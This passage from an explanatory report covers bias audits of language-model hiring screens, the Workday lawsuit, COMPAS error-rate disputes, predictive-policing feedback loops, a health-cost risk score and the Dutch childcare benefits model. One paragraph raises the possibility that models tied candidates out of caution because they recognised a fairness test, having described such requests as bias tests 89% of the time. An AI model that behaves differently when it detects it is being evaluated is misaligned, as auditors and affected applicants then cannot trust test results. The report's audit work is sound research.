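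χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, so a value of 186 practically rules it out. The formula treats every pair as independent, but each advertisement supplied four pairs, so Gao and colleagues checked the result by resampling whole advertisements. This gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The 2.12-point gap is larger than the 1.6 points for human employers and about the same as the 2.1. However, GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, while the Boston and Chicago employers called back fewer than one in ten. At such a high approval rate, the gap means that the model approved White-coded names only about 2% more often but rejected Black-coded names roughly a quarter more often, about 10.1% of the time against 7.9%.

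### Fourteen models

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 13 later models. For all but one of the 14 models, they also compared male with female names, using 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, a positive gap favours White-coded or male names and a negative gap favours Black-coded or female names.

| Model | Share advanced in race test | Only White-coded name advanced | Only Black-coded name advanced | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
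|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
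| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

None of the later models significantly favoured White-coded names. The seven from GPT-4o-mini down favoured Black-coded names by margins that remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are significant only without that correction, and the results for the remaining four are compatible with no gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, preferring the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827. Ten of the other twelve significantly favoured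 women, although the smallest of these gaps, Gemma's, is not significant after the correction.

Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in the study, advancing about 28% of women and 22% of men. US regulators use a rough guide called the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the comparison group's rate counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. Men's rate was about 79% of women's. GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap was well within the rule, with the lower selection rate about 98% of the higher, although its χ² value leaves no real doubt that the gap exists.

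Names may affect individual decisions even when the race gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but these split nearly evenly between favoring the White-coded name and favoring the Black-coded one. Because it advanced only 13% of candidates, more than two in five of the White-coded candidates it advanced would have been rejected under the Black-coded name in the pair. For an individual applicant this is arbitrary, even if neither group loses on average. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which a temperature of zero reduces but does not always eliminate. To separate that variation from the effect of the name, a tester has to submit the same file twice under the same name.

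### What may have changed since 2023

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced patterns from pretraining, the first stage of training on very large collections of text. They suggest that later models differ because of changes in post-training, which shapes how a model answers. This is plausible, but the audit does not test it, because the models also differ in size, maker and training data. A test would need to compare the same model before and after post-training. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, which the same company released within a few months of each other, had race gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

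The contrast between generations depends on a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has since retired. Another piece of evidence for a common cause, that models favouring White-coded names tend to favour men as well, depends on the same model. On the published figures, the correlation between the race and sex gaps is about 0.3 for the 13 models tested on both, but it falls to about zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is left out.

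*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a different pattern in older models. It tested seven models of about the same age, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on 120 real CVs. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV. If that result is right, a preference for women predates the models of 2024, at least outside GPT-3.5-turbo.

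The audit's other limits concern how it represents hiring. The models were given each employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no list of requirements to compare with the CV. Names were the only sign of race, and they can also suggest social class. A one-word answer can also hide differences in how a model rates applicants. When Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV in *Can AI Judge You?*, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the same model still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes-or-no decision. A small penalty for a name may likewise leave the decision unchanged.

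### Race and sex combined

Averages by race or by sex can also hide opposite effects within a group. Suppose a model scores Black women two points above white women and Black men two points below white men. If each racial group has equal numbers of men and women, the average gap between the races is zero, even though race affects the scores of both women and men.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and found a similar pattern. According to Keita and colleagues, the study used about 361,000 CVs, and the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) adds that Black women benefited.

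This may be consistent with the results for the 14 models. Gao and colleagues created Black and white versions of both sexes but published only the overall gap for each trait. Black men could therefore face a penalty even when the race gap is close to zero, and a gap in favour of Black-coded names could come mainly from women. An evaluator who already has the answers can check this by calculating the gap separately for men and women.

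### Pay, pronouns and adjectives

The same model may favour women in hiring but offer them lower salaries. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what salary to offer. The models mostly rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. With all industries combined, the pay difference was under 3 cents in the dollar.

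Keita and colleagues looked more closely at where such a pay gap comes from. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each sex in six ethnic groups. Besides the name, they changed the title, the pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and some descriptive words, such as "empathetic" for a woman and "decisive" for a man. Five models then estimated a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

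The gap could still have come from either the names or the adjectives. To find out which, Keita and colleagues changed 300 of the CVs so that some men were described with the words usually given to women, and some women with the words usually given to men. They tested the four remaining models, because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The effects on the ordinary recruiter's salary estimates are below.

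| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptive words | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the effect of the name, title and pronouns on pay is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so its pay gap came from the adjectives. The same model favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview. An auditor could report that it favours women, favours men or is neutral between identical CVs, depending on the question and on which words changed along with the name.

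It isn't obvious whether the effect of the adjectives should count as discrimination. Applicants who describe themselves differently give an employer different information, and a phrase such as "business leader" could be relevant to pay. But if people tend to describe equally capable men and women in different terms, the adjectives act as a proxy for sex, like the postcode in a loan application.

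Results for race were much less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. Keita and colleagues also asked models which group a CV suggested. The models identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. Comparisons of "Black" with "white" CVs may therefore reflect a difference in how clearly the CVs signal any group.

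### The wording of the advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidates constant and changed the advertisement. They wrote 40 advertisements, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small models then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate whose sex was explicitly stated. Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. Men's average scores were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant.

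Women scored 0.13 below men for the competitive advertisements and 0.42 above them for the collaborative ones. The study calls this a penalty for women, although the larger gap favors them. The wording clearly matters, since the gap between the sexes changed by about half a point, but these figures alone do not establish which advertisement is neutral.

To test for differences by race, the study used another 20 pairs of advertisements. One version welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Black candidates' average fell from 8.45 under the first version to 6.25 under the second, while white candidates' fell from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates had the lowest scores under both versions, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the second as penalising candidates who are not white. The cultural-fit wording removed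 the advantage that Black candidates had under the welcoming version and left them about level with white candidates.

These results do not transfer directly to audits that use names, because a model that reads "Black or African American" in a candidate's profile has a much clearer signal of race than one that reads a name, and the six models were far smaller than the leading ones. The finding still suggests that an audit based on a single advertisement, or on bare job titles, may not predict results for an employer whose advertisements are worded differently.

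### How the test affects the result

Some of the disagreement between audits may come from differences in how they test the models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) followed up an earlier study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. To see whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time.

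The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points on a callback rate of 56%, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

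Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check whether their test could detect them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The audit used only 12 basic CVs for hiring and pooled the results of the five models. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black-coded names by about a point in the larger audit, and a pooled average close to zero doesn't rule out such a gap in one model.

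Submitting one CV under four names did not show whether the models' rankings were biased. The instructions allowed ties, and the models tied the four candidates every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what these requests were for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. The ties could reflect equal treatment, caution during an apparent test, or just the identical CVs. The main ranking test therefore used candidates of differing quality, and rotated the names so that every group had strong and weak CVs, and early and late positions, equally often.

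A candidate's position in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic trait. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place. Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency in four other models, which picked the stronger of two CVs much more often when it came second. Two of these models picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and have to present the candidates in every order.

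Roy and colleagues also added Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes to their CVs and found no overall effect on scores. Individual scores could still differ widely. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the full CV, but 55 and 78 for the same weakened version. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some favoured the protected group, so these cases are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

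A test can easily produce a false gap if it compares names on different CVs. Vohra and Ravikiran made this error when they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test. Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 of a point, but the names in that smaller sample had gone to different CVs, some of them weaker. When the researchers compared the same CVs, the loss shrank to 0.01.

### Designing an audit for a particular employer

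Published audits are most useful to someone testing a real screening system as a guide to what to vary. The tester should use the employer's own advertisements and instructions, and collect answers in the form that recruiters will see. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which more realistic context produced differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. These differences might not have appeared with a short, artificial prompt.

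To test whether a language model treats applicants differently because of their names, the tester needs many names for each combination of race and sex, since one unusual name can distort a small sample. Some pairs of applications should differ only in the name, and others should also differ in pronouns, memberships or adjectives. Repeating identical requests shows how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed. The tester can also lower one group's scores by a known amount before the analysis to check that the method detects the gap.

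The number of pairs depends on how often the system changes its answer. If *d* is the share of pairs with different answers and *g* is the gap that the tester wants to detect, then for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level,

pairs needed ≈ 7.8 × *d* ÷ *g*².

A tester needs about 4,500 independent pairs to detect a gap of one percentage point in a system like GPT-3.5-turbo, where *d* was 5.8%, and about 9,000 in one like GPT-oss-120b. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many pairs. An audit with a few hundred pairs that finds "no significant difference" therefore rules out only a very large gap.

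### The case against Workday

More than 11,500 organisations use recruitment software from Workday, a US company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. They also allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff, and that the software may therefore reproduce past bias. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

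The court has so far ruled on which claims may proceed, and has not found that the software discriminated against anyone. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact. The judge's reasons, quoted in Law and the Workplace (2024), included the "sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions". Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that the judge also accepted that a software supplier could be liable under federal discrimination law as an employer's agent. This matters for suppliers other than Workday too, because suppliers often argue that only the employer makes the decision.

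At that stage a claim only has to be plausible. The plaintiffs' own figures suggest that the rejections would be weak evidence in a trial. Employers using the software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would receive none. Real chances vary between applicants, which makes long runs of rejection more common. With so many people applying, some would have Mobley's experience even if the software had no bias.

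In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let people aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this as a "low bar", and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that a closer examination follows once the parties have exchanged evidence. One tool that both sides discussed at that point, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement. The court's order says that employers see results labelled "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", for example. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused in June 2026 to remove claims under California law, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately over the age claims.

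In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination on behalf of much larger groups. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

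That comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who join such a case have mostly been turned down, so they would report rejection and silence whether or not the software had any effect. A useful comparison would need the callback rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer, or paired applications sent through the software with each feature on and off. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. They concern whether applicants can sue together, so the case could still continue without establishing whether the software treated applicants unfairly.

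## Checking what a risk score predicts: crime, health and welfare fraud

A risk score is a prediction, so an evaluator can compare it with what happened. Employers can rarely do this, because they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done the job. Courts, hospitals and benefit offices often do record a result later, and researchers have used these records to test whether scores treat groups equally. A score can pass one measure of equality and fail another, so the answer depends on which measure researchers choose. A score can also do well in every test against the records and still be unfair, if the recorded result used as the label differs from what the score's users care about.

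### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence. Its developer, Northpointe, calculates scores from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire defendants answer when they enter jail. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at the US news organisation tested the program in 2016. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The reporters matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a defendant as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and they treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

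| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scores that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high COMPAS score. Among those who were charged, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

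Northpointe's reply relied on the last row of the table. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could interpret such a score in much the same way for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica used a related standard called calibration, under which people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met both standards for race.

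ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a high score did not indicate the same risk for both sexes. A judge who gave the same score the same weight for everyone would overestimate the risk from women. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

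### Why both standards cannot hold

ProPublica and Northpointe both did their sums correctly. Chouldechova showed that their standards conflict whenever the base rates of two groups differ, apart from a few special cases. The proof rests on an equation that holds for any system that flags people:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR.

- *p* is the base rate, here the share of a group that reoffends.
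- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system flags. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

The equation can be derived by counting people. Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.6, and that half of a group of 1,000 people will reoffend. The system flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so another 200 flags fall on people who will not reoffend. There are 500 such people, so the false positive rate is 40%.

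In a second group of 1,000, only 30% will reoffend. The system flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders, along with 120 of the 700 others, for a false positive rate of about 17%. The equation gives the same results:

0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17.

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the system flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The gap disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if the system never flags anyone wrongly, and neither is likely in a criminal court.

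The false positive rates could also be equal if the system missed more reoffenders in one group. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% with the same PPV, the system would have to identify only about 26% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. Chouldechova similarly calculated that matching the white false positive rate and PPV in COMPAS would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

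In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If the white group had kept its PPV and TPR but had the Black group's base rate, its false positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 23%. The equation therefore predicts a large part of the gap that ProPublica found.

These base rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many people who reoffended in its two-year data. The error also raises the PPV, but it should have little effect on the false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated only from people who had no new arrest. The conflict between the standards does not depend on the exact base rates, as long as they differ.

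### Choosing a measure

The proof, sometimes taken as a defence of COMPAS, shows that unequal false positive rates are not enough to establish a fault in the scoring, but those unequal rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova calculated the effect of courts giving a longer sentence to everyone above the threshold. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a medium or high score added six months, then among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 1.3 months more on average than white defendants.

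Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The gap in error rates also remained at a higher threshold than ProPublica's. Some critics had thought ProPublica's threshold was too low because it counted medium scores.

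A judge deciding one defendant's case needs to know how often a high score is right, and predictive parity compares that rate across groups. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The effect of an error also depends on how the score is used. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets support. In that setting, a false positive means someone gets help they did not need, and a false negative means someone who needed help does not get it.

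Chouldechova suggests that giving up exact predictive parity is sometimes the best option. In the Broward County data, letting the positive predictive value (PPV) differ between groups by a few percentage points made it possible to bring their error rates much closer together. One way to do this is to set a different threshold for each race, but that uses race directly and can lead to a claim of disparate treatment in the United States. An evaluator should report the PPV, both error rates and the base rate for every group, and leave the decision about which measure to prioritize to someone who is accountable for it.

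### An arrest is not a crime

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new offence. Police never identify many offenders, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46% of the violent crimes and 19.4% of the property crimes they knew about. Many people ProPublica counted as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

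This would matter less if every group had the same chance of being caught. Suppose two groups offend equally often, but police arrest 50% of the offenders in the first group and 30% in the second. Like the unequal searches at the ferry port, the arrests will make the first group look more dangerous.

A test of predictive parity may not reveal the problem, because it uses the same arrests. If police later arrest 24% of the flagged people in each group, the score appears to mean the same for both. But if flagged offenders are caught as often as other offenders in their group, 48% of the flagged people in the first group have actually reoffended, compared with 80% in the second. The score is then much harsher on the first group, even though the arrest rates match.

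Nobody can tell from the Broward County data how far this happened there. More intensive policing of Black neighbourhoods would make Black defendants look riskier than they are, while unsolved crimes in those neighbourhoods would make them look less risky. Violent offences may be a somewhat better label, since police solve more of them. ProPublica found that Black defendants were also twice as likely as white defendants to receive a medium or high score for violence that proved wrong. The violence score was a poor guide for everyone, since only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

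### Patrols that confirm their own records

Arrest records cause a further problem in predictive policing programs, which use them to estimate where crime is likely and suggest where to send patrols. The offences those patrols record then become new training data.

Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, with the same amount of crime. Police have 100 patrols a week, and every ten patrols in either district record one offence. Because of past patrolling, the records start with 60 offences in East and 40 in West. The program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

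| | Offences recorded in East | Offences recorded in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 week | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| After 5 weeks | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 10 weeks | 160 | 40 | 80% |

West appears to have become free of crime because nobody is looking there.

A more cautious program might divide the patrols in proportion to the records. It would send 60 to East, where they would record six offences, and 40 to West, where they would record four. The totals would then be 66 and 44, still 60% and 40%. The split would stay the same every week, and nothing in the records would show that the districts are alike, though a police chief might take the steady split as confirmation. If East did have slightly more crime, its share of the patrols would keep growing, far beyond its share of the crime.

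Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove that such loops can send police back to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. When they included crimes reported by the public, the loop weakened but did not disappear. If residents of each district reported ten more offences a week, East's share in the example above would be 65% after ten weeks instead of 80%. The loop is therefore probably strongest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report.

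The loop produces racial bias when the districts differ in ethnic make-up. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a widely used program, flagged mainly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots, reinforcing existing inequality. More patrols there lead to more arrests, and a longer arrest record can later raise a resident's score in a program like COMPAS.

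Police can break the loop without replacing the software by adjusting its input data to account for where officers were sent, as Ensign and colleagues did. In the example, dividing each week's recorded offences by the number of patrols is enough. Six offences from 60 patrols and four from 40 both come to one offence per ten patrols, so the districts no longer differ. This requires a record of where the patrols went, which an evaluator should ask for along with the crime figures.

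### Health costs in place of illness

Courts cannot easily replace the label, because they have no record of crimes that nobody detected, but a hospital has more labels to choose from. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs who would get extra care. They compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the extra care automatically.

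The program did not use race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients' test results also showed more uncontrolled illness, including worse blood pressure and diabetes. The test results matter because a count of diagnoses could miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

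The cause was the label the developer had trained the program to predict, the cost of a patient's care, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, and hospitals treated the Black patients as if they were healthier.

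Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias only because they compared the scores with illness, which the program had not been trained to predict. A test of calibration against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate the effect on patients, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kind of records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The simulation produced a larger change because it used patients' recorded illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them.

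The researchers then worked with the developer on a label that combined health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, without adding missing patients to the training data or removing prejudiced entries. The cost records were accurate but reflected unequal care, and the harm came from using them to measure need.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

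The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also involved a doubtful label, as well as the direct use of nationality. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits department used a program called the risk classification model to choose which childcare and rent benefit applications its staff should check.

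Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's features was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Parents did not need to be citizens to qualify, only to live in the country legally and to work or study. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that using citizenship did not mean that nationality was a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected this, and the government's claim is hard to accept because applicants without Dutch nationality were more likely to be selected for a check.

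Deleting the citizenship feature would not have solved the problem. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament, revealed that the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number. According to the department's own documents, this was meant to establish how long someone had been in the Netherlands, which made it a proxy for nationality or migration.

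The same letter reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. It also stated that lack of Dutch nationality was never enough on its own to get an application selected. Even if so, it could still have led to the selection of someone who already scored highly on other features. A tester could measure this effect by scoring each application twice and changing only the citizenship entry, as in the paired audits of hiring, but the government has said that it can no longer reconstruct the selections.

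In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator later fined it 2.75 million euros, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The tax authority had also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. In May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

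### What the model learned to call an error

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021) explains that staff proposed features based on past experience, and the model learned which combinations best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. The labels came from the decisions of staff who had checked earlier applications. Until October 2019 they applied the rules so strictly that a missing document, or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, could make the whole application incorrect. The model therefore learned to find people who had trouble with paperwork as well as people who were not entitled to the money.

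A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 criticised the department for confusing the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The model was meant to find applications with mistakes, but its first training examples in 2013 included checked cases from a register of suspected fraud. Many people in a later version of that register were put on a watch list, so staff checked every application they made, and the results became training data too. As with the patrols, people the department already suspected supplied a disproportionate share of the examples of error.

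*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits department, Dienst Toeslagen, found that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. The rate is high, but staff knew that these applications had been selected as risky, and they used the same strict rules that had produced the training labels. Without a comparison group of randomly chosen applications, the figure doesn't show how much better than chance the model was, or whether it was equally good for Dutch and foreign parents.

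### Harm from the model, the officials and the rules

The model selected people for checks but did not determine whether they were entitled to benefit. Selection itself caused delays. Dienst Toeslagen says that new applicants were not paid until staff had finished checking, while people who had reported a change continued to receive their old amount. The model exposed some groups to these delays, and to everything that followed, more often than others.

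Officials and rules caused the worst financial damage. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority could reclaim all the benefit a family had received, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a late contribution. Parents who were labelled as fraudsters and owed more than €3,000 were automatically classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and lost the right to repay in instalments. Low-income families received the largest benefits, so they often had the most to repay. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud.

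Staff who checked an application were not told why it had a high score, so they could not discount the part that came from nationality. When parents asked what they had done wrong, the tax authority often refused to explain.

Officials also selected people by nationality without the model. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. Selecting them required only a database search. If nationality counts as national origin here, this met the UN committee's definition of racial profiling.

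The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared parents of foreign and Dutch descent across several kinds of check. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that both groups had the same odds of the outcome.

| Check or label | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries by the CAF anti-fraud team | 16.10 | team disbanded |
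| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Rule selecting high benefit amounts | 5.60 | 3.52 |

These figures are odds ratios, so parents of foreign descent were not exactly 8.39 times as likely to be selected. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when few people are selected, but the difference grows as selection becomes more common. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the Institute found these parents up to twice as likely to be selected on average across all checks, so the size of the disparity depended heavily on the kind of check.

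The largest disparity was in the inquiries led by the CAF team, which investigated suspected organised fraud, often through childcare agencies. A simple rule that selected large payments also produced a big disparity, although it did not use nationality and was not trained on past cases. The model was therefore one source of unequal treatment among several. The figures are not adjusted for income or family size, so they cannot show how much of any gap was due to ethnicity. The gap in labels of intent or gross negligence also partly reflects the earlier gaps, because a group that is checked more often will receive more labels even if staff treat everyone alike afterwards.

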